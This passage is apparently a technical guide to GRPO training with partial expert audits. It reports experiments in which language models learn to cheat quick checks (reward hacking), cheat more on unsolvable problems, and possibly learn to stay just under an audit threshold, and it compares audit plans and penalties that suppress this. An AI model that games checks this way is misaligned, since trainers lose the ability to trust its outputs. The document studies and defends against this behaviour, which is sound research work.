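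The second method also works without a proxy, which matters when an expert grades stories or research plans. If all completions in an unaudited group get the same fill value, their advantages are zero, and an audited group gets its full-audit advantages divided by $q$. In the running example with scores from 0.9 to 0.1, the expert would read all eight completions in every eighth group instead of one completion in every group. The best completion would then get 8 × 1.37, or about +10.9, in the groups the expert reads and zero in the rest, for an average of +1.37. Since the factor of 8 is the same for every audited group, this amounts to running ordinary GRPO on the audited groups alone.

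Auditing whole groups preserves the expert's grades, whereas a single audit with the division reduces them to pass or fail. Its variance is also fairly low. With centered advantages, the variance summed over the group is 4.2, compared with 17.6 for one zero-filled audit per group and 3.6 when the fill value is a good guess. But the expert covers fewer prompts, and the guess takes little effort to make, so whole-group audits mainly suit a trainer who wants to keep the division.

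### The LeetCode and Countdown-Code experiments

Li and colleagues tested these rules in two tasks where an automatic strong check could stand in for the expert. All runs lasted 40 steps and started from a checkpoint where about a quarter of the completions were cheats.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B, small adapter trained | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, all weights trained |
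| Prompts × completions per step | 16 × 16 | 32 × 8 |
| Strong check | The problem's real tests | The expression uses the given numbers and reaches the given target |
| Reward for a pass / a failure | 3.5 / 0.5 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
| Penalty for a caught cheat | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Share of passes audited | 33% | 28% |

The two main comparisons used three seeds each, and many of the others used one. The team fixed each comparison's main measure and decision rule before running it. The strong check labeled every training completion for measurement, but only the audited labels affected training.

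### Why a caught cheat must score below a failure

The natural choice is to give a caught cheat the reward $b$, the same as any other wrong answer. But if a group contains only cheats and failures, catching every cheat makes all eight or sixteen rewards equal, so every advantage is zero. The audit then stops cheating from being rewarded in that group but doesn't discourage it, while cheats in unaudited groups still get positive advantages. With partial audits, the net advantage of cheating across such groups is therefore positive.

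Lowering the caught cheat's reward to $2b - a$ puts it as far below a failure as a pass is above one. In the same group, every advantage then keeps its size and changes its sign. The penalties of −2.5 and −0.8 come from this formula. If advantages are only centered, a harsher penalty discourages cheating more strongly. If they are also divided by the group's standard deviation, any penalty reward below $b$ has the same effect in a group of cheats and failures. A LeetCode run with a penalty of −0.25 instead of −2.5 also suppressed cheating.

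In the LeetCode experiments, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step and scoring caught cheats as failures left cheating at 46% of completions over the last ten steps. Auditing eight random groups the same way left it at 42%. With the penalty of −2.5, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes reduced cheating to 0.04%.

Even a full audit was unreliable unless caught cheats were penalized by scoring them below failures. When caught cheats scored the same as failures, three seeds ended with 21%, 1% and 8% cheats. With the penalty, all three ended with none. Without the penalty, full audits discouraged cheating only in groups that also contained correct answers, so a model could go on cheating on problems it could not solve. On held-out problems, one of the models trained without the penalty cheated more on the hardest third than on the easiest third (4.5% against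 0.2%).

### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first

With the mirrored penalty, randomly auditing a third of the passes is too little to work. When a group contains only cheats and failures, training on it discourages cheating if the group is audited and encourages cheating equally strongly if it isn't. Random whole-group audits therefore discourage cheating overall only if they cover more than half of such groups.

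To do better on the same budget, the trainer has to find the groups where an audit has the most effect. Under the division, a pass has a larger advantage when fewer other passes share its group, by the earlier formula for several positive verdicts. In a group of 16 with no malformed answers, a cheat's advantage is 3.75 if it is the only pass, 1.68 if there are four passes and 0.56 if there are twelve. One audit that reverses the lone cheat changes its advantage by 7.5, while each audit in a group with twelve cheats produces a change of only 1.1.

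Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until they have used the budget. If the next group doesn't fit, they audit it with a probability that makes the expected number of audited completions equal the budget. They prove that this order minimizes the total advantage on cheats among plans that audit whole groups, choose them by pass count and use one fixed penalty. The proof requires that an audit's value not rise with the number of passes. This condition could fail if groups with few passes contained mostly correct answers and groups with many contained mostly cheats.

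In LeetCode, this order removed nearly all cheating within about ten steps on every seed. In the last ten steps, cheats made up at most 0.2% of completions, compared with 36 to 52% when random whole groups were audited under the same penalty and budget rule. Auditing random single completions had almost the same result as no audits. On held-out problems, the models trained with random whole-group audits cheated in 49 to 62% of their answers, compared with at most 0.3% for those trained with fewest passes first. The starting checkpoint cheated in 15%.

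The fewest-passes-first plan also used only about half as many strong checks as either random plan. The budget is a share of the passes, so it shrinks when cheats stop passing. Part of the plan's advantage is that more of its audits caught a cheat, 55 to 63% in the first five steps compared with 44 to 46% for random groups.

Accuracy on held-out LeetCode problems did not differ detectably between the plans, even though one model cheated on half of them. Many of the cheating models' answers attempted the exploit but also solved the problem correctly. In Countdown-Code, random whole-group audits left cheating at 50% on one seed, and held-out accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with fewest passes first.

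A weakness of the order is that groups with many passes have no chance of an audit once the budget runs out. In the LeetCode runs that scored caught cheats as failures, cheating spread until over 80% of the cheats were in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16. The groups with the fewest passes then held no more cheats than randomly chosen groups. With the penalty, cheating collapsed before it spread that far.

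The same weakness appears with a smaller budget. Auditing 20% of passes was enough in LeetCode on both seeds, but auditing 10% left cheating at 40 and 45%. At the 10% budget, a harsher penalty of −11.5 held cheating down for about 15 steps, but cheating then rose again and reached 45% within ten steps of a continued run. Weighted advantages at 10% reduced cheating to 0.8% on the one seed tested. So did a variant of fewest passes first that multiplied the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1. Because of the division, making the penalty harsher soon stops having any effect, but a weight applied after the division still has one.

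### Whole groups or single completions

The division also removes the equivalence between whole-group and scattered audits that holds for centered advantages. Whole-group audits link the completions' rewards, much as the shared tool result does in Gupta's model.

Which unit works better depends on the penalty. Li and colleagues calculate the total advantage on cheats, divided by 16, for a group of eight cheats, two correct answers and six failures, where each pass has a 40% chance of an audit:

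| Reward for a caught cheat | Whole group audited together | Passes audited separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.116 | +0.132 |
| −11.5 | +0.033 | −0.149 |

A harsh penalty on one cheat also raises the group's standard deviation, which shrinks the positive advantages of uncaught cheats in the same group. Auditing completions separately spreads this effect over many groups, whereas auditing whole groups leaves the unaudited groups unaffected. In LeetCode training runs with a reward of −11.5, separate audits ended with 32 to 39 points less cheating than whole-group audits on two seeds, which fits the calculation. With a reward of 0, there was no clear difference across three seeds.

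Auditing completions separately also adds noise that auditing whole groups avoids. If a group contains several similar cheats and the expert catches only some, the update depends on which ones. Li and colleagues measured this by randomly swapping the penalties among the cheats in partly audited groups. The swaps changed the update's estimated effect on cheating by about as much as its average effect in one set of batches, and by about twice its average effect in another.

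### Why the unbiased corrections lost accuracy

Both weighting methods suppressed cheating in Countdown-Code, but they did not produce the best models. The table shows results from one seed, with percentages over the last ten steps.

| Audit plan | Advantages | Cheats | Correct answers | Strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | Normalized | 0.12% | 48.1% | 5,089 |
| Fewest passes first | Normalized | 0.08% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
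| Fewest passes first | Centered | 0.00% | 54.3% | 1,559 |
| Random groups, fixed penalty | Normalized | 50.12% | 40.4% | 2,368 |
| Single completions, weighted rewards | Centered | 0.82% | 38.7% | 1,341 |
| Single completions, weighted rewards | Normalized | 19.06% | 42.5% | 1,832 |
| Whole groups, weighted advantages | Normalized | 2.19% | 39.8% | 1,429 |
| The same, with more audits where few answers pass | Normalized | 0.27% | 44.7% | 1,498 |

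Adding the division to weighted rewards let far more cheating through, but it also raised the share of correct answers by four percentage points. The unbiased version, which leaves out the division, therefore learned less of the task on this seed.

Runs with three seeds confirmed that weighted advantages do worse than fewest passes first, scoring 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points lower on held-out problems. The gap is similar to the one already reported for weighted rewards. Some of the weighted models' answers hit the length limit (up to 23% on one seed), but almost none became correct when allowed to continue to twice that length.

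For a given batch, weighted advantages give the same update as the full audit on average, and the full audit lost little or no accuracy. The drop in accuracy must therefore come from the randomness around that average and from how the method spreads its audits.

In the group of four cheats and four failures, a cheat's weighted advantage is either +0.94 or −5.75, with a standard deviation of 3.0 around an average of −0.94. Fewest passes first uses no weights, so its advantages in the same group are always +0.94 or −0.94. They vary less from step to step, but their average differs from the full audit's.

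If noise is the cause, reducing it should recover the accuracy. To reduce it, Li and colleagues kept weighted advantages but gave groups with fewer passes a higher audit probability, choosing the proportions to lower the variance. Held-out accuracy rose by 6.8 points, to 1.2 points below fewest passes first. This result comes from a single seed, and choosing the proportions took 5,250 strong checks that the training budget does not include. The team has not identified which part of the randomness lowers accuracy.

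The division doesn't explain the gap either, although the main runs of fewest passes first used it and the weighted-reward runs were only centered. Fewest passes first did even better without the division, gaining 4 to 11 points in training correctness across three seeds and about 2 points on held-out problems in the two seeds measured. However, its completions grew longer, and training generated 18 to 30% more tokens.

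This penalty for noise does not appear in every experiment. In LeetCode, weighted advantages gave about the same accuracy as fewest passes first, though hardly anything changed accuracy there. In Wang's arithmetic experiment, weighted rewards with 5% of the responses checked came within two points of full verification. The better method also seems to depend on the budget, since weighted advantages still worked in LeetCode at 10%, where fewest passes first did not. At budgets this small, the weights are larger and the noise is worse, but a biased plan may leave too many groups unaudited to change the model's behavior.

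Li and colleagues list several limits:

- The experiments cover two tasks, models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and 40 steps that start after cheating has appeared. Cheating might return in longer runs.
- The strong check was cheap in both tasks. They have not tested one that is expensive or makes mistakes, and a check with blind spots would push the model toward them.
- With three seeds, the accuracy lead over weighted rewards is only borderline significant (p = 0.055 in training and 0.040 on held-out problems). Several other results rest on one seed.
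- Their main measures, cheating and correctness during training, missed the growth in answer length.
- The analysis describes one update from a fixed model. The sign of the total advantage on cheats at the start predicted whether cheating would disappear in 33 of 39 runs, but its size did not rank the plans. A rule that lowered it further than fewest passes first trained worse.
- The mirrored penalty is exact only when every answer that fails the quick check gets the same reward.

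The second limit is the most serious for expert grading. Sorting groups by passes also requires a pass-or-fail check on every completion, which stories don't have. A cheap grader with a cutoff could provide one, but nobody tried that in these experiments.

### Projected audit correction

The method that Moya and colleagues proposed in September 2026 leaves both rewards and advantages alone and corrects the weights directly. It lets GRPO take its usual step on the quick check's rewards, including the division by the standard deviation. The audits then supply a separate direction that makes cheats less likely:

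1. Audit each passing answer with probability $p$. Count each cheat found as $1/p$ and everything else as zero.
2. Subtract the average of the other counts in the group from each count, multiply by the completion's gradient and average over the batch. This gives $\hat h$, an unbiased estimate of the direction that makes cheats more likely.
3. Estimate $\hat g$, the direction that makes passing more likely, from the quick check's rewards in the same way.
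4. Remove the part of $\hat h$ that lies along $\hat g$, which leaves $v = \hat h - \dfrac{\hat g^\top \hat h}{\lVert \hat g\rVert^2}\,\hat g$.
5. Scale $v$ to the length of the optimizer's step, or to a fixed minimum if that step is very short, and subtract it from the weights.

The division cannot shrink the audit results because they never enter the GRPO rewards. The projection in the fourth step is meant to protect correct answers. Every passing answer is either correct or a cheat. If the quick check never rejects a correct answer, a small correction that lowers the chance of cheating without changing the chance of passing must raise the chance of a correct answer by the same amount.

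The last step brings back a version of the cancellation because it gives the correction a fixed length. A batch with one detected cheat can therefore move the weights as far as a batch with ten. This makes the change in the weights biased, even though the estimate $\hat h$ is unbiased.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a digit-substitution task, training a small adapter on the model Qwen2-0.5B. Each run lasted 20 rounds, with 16 completions per round. The table gives mean test results over five seeds.

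| Training | Share of passes audited | Correct | Cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the passes took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for a full audit. The result is strong for so few labels, but the task was small and its rule tables appeared in both training and test problems. The projection contributed little to the final result, though it did speed up learning under a full audit. After five rounds of full auditing, correctness on separate problems was 85% with the projection and 66% without it.

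Li and colleagues could not reproduce the success in Countdown-Code. The original rule made the model collapse within one step when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. They then changed the rule to measure the projection using AdamW's step scaling, and tuned the size of the correction on a separate checkpoint. Cheating still rose to 65% of completions, and only 18% were correct. Without the projection, cheating ended at 15%.

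Their explanation is that GRPO rewards cheats at every step while the projection removes the part of the correction that directly opposes that reward. This is consistent with the original theorem, which guarantees fewer cheats only if the remaining correction outweighs the pressure toward cheating. The October runs used one seed and tested an adaptation that the original guarantees do not cover, so they are weak evidence against the September method in the setting where those guarantees apply. But in both studies the model ended up at least as accurate without the projection, so a trainer who wants to try the method could start by leaving that step out.

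### Frequent small penalties and rare large ones

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether harsher penalties can make up for fewer audits. They varied the audit probability and the size of the fine together so that the expected fine stayed the same. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on scores from a proxy reward model, and used the average score of two larger reward models as the trusted score for audits. An audited completion received the trusted score minus a fine, instead of the proxy score. The fine grew with how far the proxy had overrated the completion beyond a set tolerance.

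Their trainer used RLOO, as in the arithmetic experiment, and did not divide by the standard deviation. Each run generated about 307,000 completions. The table shows how often independent judges preferred the final model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Audit probability | Fine per unit of overrating | Audits per run | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 66.6% |
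| 2% | 50 | about 6,100 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | about 15,400 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | about 61,400 | 71.4% |
| 100% | none | about 307,000 | 75.7% |

Across the three rows with fines, the win rate rose by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in the audit probability, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5 points. Each row averages three seeds. Most of the improvement came between 2% and 5%, and the change from 5% to 20% is too small to distinguish from variation between seeds.

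With centered advantages, fines with the same expected value contribute equally to the expected update, so they should differ only in the noise they add. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to that noise. The most negative advantage in training was −28.7 with the rare large fines, −7.5 with the frequent small ones and −1.3 without audits. At the 2% rate, a few fined completions dominated each update. This fits the Countdown-Code result, where corrections that were right on average also trained worse models because they were rare and large.

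The rows also differ because more audits replace more proxy scores with trusted ones. Auditing 5% without a fine gave a win rate of 68.0%, so this replacement seems to account for less than half of the gain at that rate. There was no run without a fine at 20%, where replacement could account for a larger share.

Dividing by the standard deviation would probably have made the rare fines look even worse. Normalized advantages have a ceiling, so when a group contains one heavily fined completion, fines of 5 and 50 have nearly the same effect. Each audit under the 2% plan would then apply about the same push as one under the 20% plan, but audits would happen only a tenth as often.

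The plan with frequent audits did better, which suggests that raising the penalty is a poor substitute for auditing more. But that plan used ten times as many audits, so the result does not show how to allocate a fixed number of them.

Wang and colleagues also tried auditing the completions whose proxy score exceeded a second proxy's score by a set margin. They intended the margin to select 5% of completions, but the two scores disagreed more often as the model changed, and the rule audited 8.2%. It gave the highest win rate of any plan that audited only some completions, 73.1%, but its gain per audit was no larger than that of random selection at 5%.

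There were also 3.7% more completions just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the difference just includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that the model was learning to stay under the threshold. A more certain drawback of a fixed threshold is that completions below it have no chance of an audit, so weighting cannot correct their rewards.

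## Testing a training setup before spending expert time

Made-up scores can reveal most of the faults described so far, so a trainer can check for them before an expert reads any completions. A short script tests the advantage code, and a review of the library's settings shows what other steps turn rewards into weight updates.

### The enumeration test

The group of eight with scores from 0.9 down to 0.1 allows only eight different single audits, so a script can try them all:

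1. Make eight copies of the group, each with its own prompt label. Audit only the first completion in the first copy, only the second in the second copy, and so on.
2. Enter the rewards as the real run would. With zero fill and an audit probability of 1/8, the audited completion gets eight times its score and the others get zero.
3. Pass all 64 rewards through the trainer's own advantage code in one call, and read the advantages at the last point before the loss.
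4. Average each completion's eight advantages and compare the results with the centered full-audit values, which run from +0.4 to −0.4.

This test needs no language model. In verl, an open-source training library from ByteDance, the advantage function takes only rewards, group labels and a mask that marks the tokens of each completion. If a library computes advantages inside its training loop, the test can instead use a reward function that looks up the planned rewards.

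| What the code does | Average for the score of 0.9 | Average for the score of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the group's mean | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Subtracts the mean of the other seven (RLOO) | +0.46 | −0.46 |
| Subtracts the group's mean, divides by the batch's standard deviation | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Subtracts the group's mean, leaves out the factor of 8 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Subtracts the group's mean, divides by the group's standard deviation | 0 | 0 |
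| Receives only the audited completion (verl) | +0.90 | +0.10 |

The code passes if all eight averages are the same multiple of the full-audit values, because changing the learning rate can correct for a common factor. The first four rows pass and the last two fail.

The last row comes from a special case in verl. If a group contains only one score, the code sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the raw reward becomes the advantage. A trainer who drops the unaudited completions would therefore give a positive advantage to every completion the expert reads, including the worst.

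A second prompt in the same call tests the baseline. If its eight completions would all score 0.1, each completion's advantage should average zero. If the code subtracts the mean of the whole batch instead of the group's mean, the advantages average −0.2 before any division.

### Variations that reveal other faults

The test should use the same kind of scores the expert will give. With right-or-wrong scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation only rescales the averages, so code can pass the test and still fail with graded scores.

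Setting unequal audit probabilities tests the weighting. For example, the completion that scores 0.4 might have a 30% chance of being audited and the others 10% each. The script must then weight each draw by its probability when it averages.

| What the code does | Score 0.9 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides each score by its own probability | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Multiplies every score by 8 | +0.24 | +0.48 | −0.40 |
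| Divides by each probability, then by the group's standard deviation | −0.07 | +0.49 | −0.07 |

In both faulty rows, the completion that the expert reads most often gets the highest advantage.

If the run will use a proxy reward, the test should include the proxy's scores. Omitting the factor of 8 is harmless with zero fill and equal probabilities, but it turns the difference estimator into overwriting. With that error, the worst completion in the running example averages +0.30.

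To test the loss averaging, the script also has to compute the loss. It can give the best completion 200 tokens, the worst 2,000 and the other six 500 each, and use invented log-probabilities that are the same for the old and new model weights. The derivative of the loss with respect to each token's log-probability is then minus the advantage times the token's weight in the loss. Averaged over the eight audits, the best and worst completions should have derivatives of equal size and opposite sign. Under sequence averaging, the derivative is ten times as large for the best completion because it is shorter. If the code masks unaudited completions out of the loss, both derivatives have the same sign, so training would make the worst completion more likely.

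Running this test once with all 64 completions together and once in micro-batches shows which token count the code divides by. With large models, a whole batch rarely fits in memory, so trainers process it in micro-batches and add up the gradients. The derivatives should be the same either way. If they differ, the code is dividing by the number of tokens in each micro-batch.

For scattered audits, a group of eight has $2^8 = 256$ possible patterns, few enough to enumerate. A pattern with $n$ audits has probability $p^n(1-p)^{8-n}$. The script should use the real audit probability, because some faults appear only when the weights are large. AReaL's *Configurations*, the settings reference for a training library from inclusionAI, lists a default limit of 20 on the absolute value of any reward. At an audit probability of 1/8, the largest reward in the running example is 7.2, so the limit has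 no effect. At 0.01, a score of 0.9 becomes 90 and a score of 0.2 becomes 20, and the limit reduces both to 20. The seven best completions then all have an average advantage of +0.0125.

The limit could also undo a penalty for cheating. In the LeetCode task, weighting at a 10% audit rate would give a caught cheat a reward of 3.5 − 6/0.1 = −56.5. Limiting this to −20 would raise the average reward for cheating from −2.5 to 1.15, above the reward of 0.5 for an honest failure.

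### Settings in three training libraries

The next table compares verl and AReaL with TRL, the library from the AI company Hugging Face. The TRL entries come from the library's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, which covers the development version after release 1.6.0. All three libraries change often, so anyone using them should save the full configuration at the start of each run and repeat the enumeration test after an upgrade.

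| Choice | TRL | verl | AReaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean to subtract | Group | Group, if `adv_estimator` is `grpo` | `mean_level`: `batch` (default), `group` or none |
| Standard deviation to divide by | `scale_rewards`: `group` (default), `batch` or `none` | `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo`: true (default) or false | `std_level`: `batch` (default), `group` or none |
| Token averaging, whole batch | `loss_type`: `dapo` (default) | `loss_agg_mode`: `token-mean` (default) | No option listed |
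| Token averaging, local batch | `bnpo` | `token-mean`, if the caller passes no total | No option listed |
| Sequence averaging | `grpo` | `seq-mean-token-mean` | No option listed |
| Constant divisor | `dr_grpo` | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | No option listed |
| Completions per prompt | 8 | 1 | Set in each configuration |

In TRL, the `bnpo` loss averages over tokens in the local batch only, so with one completion per device it is identical to sequence averaging. A trainer who chose it to avoid the length bias would still have the full bias in that case.

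verl's *Config Explanation* gives `gae`, which belongs to PPO, as the default advantage method. Switching to `grpo` without also raising the number of completions per prompt leaves groups of one, and the raw reward becomes the advantage. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a parameter guide in Chinese, confirms that dividing by the group's standard deviation and averaging over tokens are the defaults.

According to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, Dr. GRPO requires three changes: dividing the loss by a constant, not dividing advantages by the standard deviation, and removing the penalty for moving away from the reference model. But the constant is the padded length of the batch unless the trainer also sets `loss_scale_factor`, so it changes from batch to batch if each batch is padded to its longest completion.

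AReaL has separate steps for normalizing rewards (`reward_norm`) and advantages (`adv_norm`). Both are off unless the configuration includes them, and with both off AReaL doesn't subtract a mean. *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms*, by Zeng, Fu and colleagues, lists the batch mean and standard deviation as the `adv_norm` settings for GRPO, so a group baseline has to come from `reward_norm`. It also says that AReaL removes the division by completion length, but not what the loss is divided by instead, so the derivative test is worth running on AReaL.

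### Choices in published recipes

The published recipes of 2025 and 2026 do not agree on either choice.

| Recipe | Divisor | Loss averaging |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO (2025) | Group's standard deviation | Tokens |
| Dr. GRPO (2025) | None | Constant |
| CISPO, from the MiniMax-M1 report (2025) | Group's standard deviation | Tokens |
| GSPO, used for Qwen3 (2025) | Group's standard deviation | Sequences |
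| Lite PPO (2025) | Batch's standard deviation | Tokens |
| SAPO, from the Qwen team (2025) | Group's standard deviation | Sequences |
| AReaL's usual practice (2026) | Batch's standard deviation | No division by length |
| Audited runs of Li and colleagues (2026) | Group's standard deviation in most runs, none in others | Tokens |

Only Li and colleagues trained with missing scores, so the other rows are weak evidence about audits. Some of the choices also reflect habit. Zeng and colleagues divide by the batch's standard deviation for compatibility with earlier versions, though they acknowledge that not dividing may work better.

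Lite PPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* reproduces it with `scale_rewards="batch"` and `loss_type="dapo"`, and reports that Lite PPO's developers found it better than GRPO and DAPO. It is also the recipe that needs the least change for audits, because dividing by the same number across the batch preserves the expert's grades.

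Copying a recipe's settings may not reproduce the whole recipe. Hugging Face gives settings for DAPO but notes that TRL does not support dynamic sampling, the step that produced DAPO's largest gain. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Hugging Face uses 16 completions per prompt and a reference penalty of 0.001, whereas TRL defaults to 8 completions and a penalty of 0.

### Second normalizations and other hidden steps

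Turning off division by the standard deviation in one place may leave it on in another. In verl, setting `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to false removes GDPO's division within each group but not its final normalization over the batch. TRL also applies this kind of final normalization when `multi_objective_aggregation` is `normalize_then_sum`. An example in RLinf's *YAML Configuration* sets `adv_type: grpo` and `normalize_advantages: True`, which may also normalize the advantages twice.

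A second normalization over the batch usually only rescales the update, but verl computes it over tokens, so longer completions count for more in the mean it subtracts. With the lengths from the derivative test, this raises every advantage by 0.14, so the best completion averages +0.54 and the worst −0.26 before the division by the standard deviation. The enumeration test therefore reveals this fault even in the advantages if the completions have unequal lengths. A second normalization within the group would also cancel any weights applied to the advantages.

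Filters for silent groups can also discard the audited ones. Zeng and colleagues give an example filter for AReaL that keeps a group only if its mean reward is above 0 and below 1. This works when a program scores every completion as 1 or 0. But if one completion in a group of eight is audited and its reward is weighted by 8, a verdict of "right" makes the group mean exactly 1, and a verdict of "wrong" makes it 0 or −1, depending on the coding. The filter therefore drops every audited group. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* instead selects prompts whose rewards have a nonzero standard deviation, which remains correct with weighted rewards.

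The way TRL handles missing rewards can also cause errors. According to an older version of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a reward function can return `None` for a completion, and the trainer then adds up the rewards from the remaining functions. If one function returns the proxy reward and another returns the expert's score or `None`, an audited completion gets the sum of both. In the running example, the worst completion's reward rises from 1.0 to 1.1 because the expert gave it 0.1. The second function should return the weighted difference, $(s-q)/p$, instead of the score.

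The trainer can also waste an audit by discarding the completion afterward. When TRL generates text with vLLM, a separate program, it by default drops a completion from the loss if the training program assigns it more than three times the probability that vLLM does. Where the code allows it, the trainer should apply such filters before drawing completions to audit.

By default, all three libraries also clip gradients, scaling down any with a norm above 1.0. If a batch contained only one audited group, auditing the best completion would produce a gradient about nine times as large as auditing the worst, and scaling both to the same norm would remove that difference. The group's standard deviation causes the same loss of information, but clipping affects the whole batch. The effect is milder when a batch contains many audits. The enumeration test can't detect clipping because it happens after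 the loss is computed, so the trainer should log how often gradients are clipped and by how much.

### A rehearsal without the expert

Before the real run, the trainer can test the setup on a task where a program can replace the expert, as in the arithmetic and programming experiments.

The real prompts need a check too, because a poor prompt format can leave almost nothing to learn from. Hou found that a 1-billion-parameter model solved only 0.08% of grade-school problems when the prompt had no worked examples. At that rate, about 99.4% of groups of eight would contain only wrong answers, so a run of 6,400 groups would produce about 40 useful ones. With three examples in the prompt, the model solved 18.3%, and 80% of groups had both right and wrong answers. An expert could find such a problem by reading a few dozen answers before training starts.

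### What to log during training

The table assumes groups of eight, audits at a 5% rate, a flat fill value and centered advantages.

| Quantity | Expected value | Likely fault if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of silent groups | 66% | If higher, one verdict equals the fill value, or a reward limit removes differences |
| Audits per informative group | 1.2 | About 10 on hard prompts means that "wrong" verdicts have no effect |
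| Correlation between audit score and applied advantage | Close to 1 | Near 0 means that the division has removed the grades |
| Weight per token, divided by the advantage, by answer length | The same for short and long answers | Higher for short answers means sequence averaging or a local token count |
| Length of audited answers, right and wrong separately | Similar trends | If only wrong answers grow, suspect the length weights or the group's standard deviation |
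| Accuracy on a fully audited held-out sample | Rises with the training reward | If it falls while the reward rises, the model is exploiting the proxy |

TRL logs the share of groups with equal rewards as `frac_reward_zero_std`. With a proxy reward, this number can stay near zero even when the expert has read nothing, so the share of groups with at least one audit needs to be logged separately. The number of useful groups also varies a lot in ordinary training. At the reported points in Hou's runs with full scoring, removing groups with equal rewards left between 112 and 184 of the 256 completions in a batch.

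A scatter plot should accompany the correlation. With a fill value of 0.5, the division reduces the running example's scores to pass or fail, but the correlation is still 0.91. The plot would show two flat lines instead of a slope. With the difference estimator, the advantage depends mostly on how far the expert disagrees with the proxy, so the plot should use $s-q$ in place of the score.

The fourth row covers the weights that the code applies, which can be logged without extra computation. Measuring how much each length range contributes to the gradient requires separate gradient computations, so a trainer might do that for one batch every few hundred steps. Under a constant divisor, long answers should supply more of the gradient in total.

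The held-out sample needs a grader separate from the training reward. Hou at first used the training reward for validation too, so runs rewarded only for correct formatting showed an "accuracy" near 100% for all 80 steps. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and advises checking the reward's components first when this happens.

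The sample must also be large enough. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 test cases changed when the test grew to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8 points with 36 answers and 5 points with 100. Reading 100 stories at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, so a trainer may have time for this only at the start, middle and end of a run. These readings are more informative if the prompts stay the same and the reader doesn't know which checkpoint wrote each story.

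### Settings for each audit arrangement

The last table omits loss averaging because the same choice suits every row, either averaging over all tokens in the batch or dividing by a fixed constant. "Centered" means `scale_rewards="none"` in TRL, `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo=False` in verl, and a single normalization in AReaL with `mean_level` set to `group` and `std_level` to none. "Tested" means that someone trained a language model with that arrangement.

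| Audits | Scores | Settings | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per group, equal chances | Right or wrong | Weighted rewards, centered. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is also safe if the fill value is not above or below both scores | Derived |
| One per group | Graded | Weighted rewards, centered, with the average of past scores as the fill value. A batch-wide divisor is optional | Derived |
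| Scattered | Right or wrong | Weighted rewards, centered, with the difference estimator if a good proxy exists | Tested: near full-audit accuracy in arithmetic, but lower accuracy than a biased plan in Countdown-Code |
| Scattered | Graded | Weighted rewards, centered, with many small corrections rather than a few large ones | Derived |
| Random whole groups, no proxy | Either | Ordinary GRPO on the audited groups, with or without the division | Derived |
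| Whole groups, to catch answers that cheat a quick check | Right or wrong | Fewest passes first, with caught cheats scored below honest failures, with or without the division | Tested: two tasks, up to three seeds |
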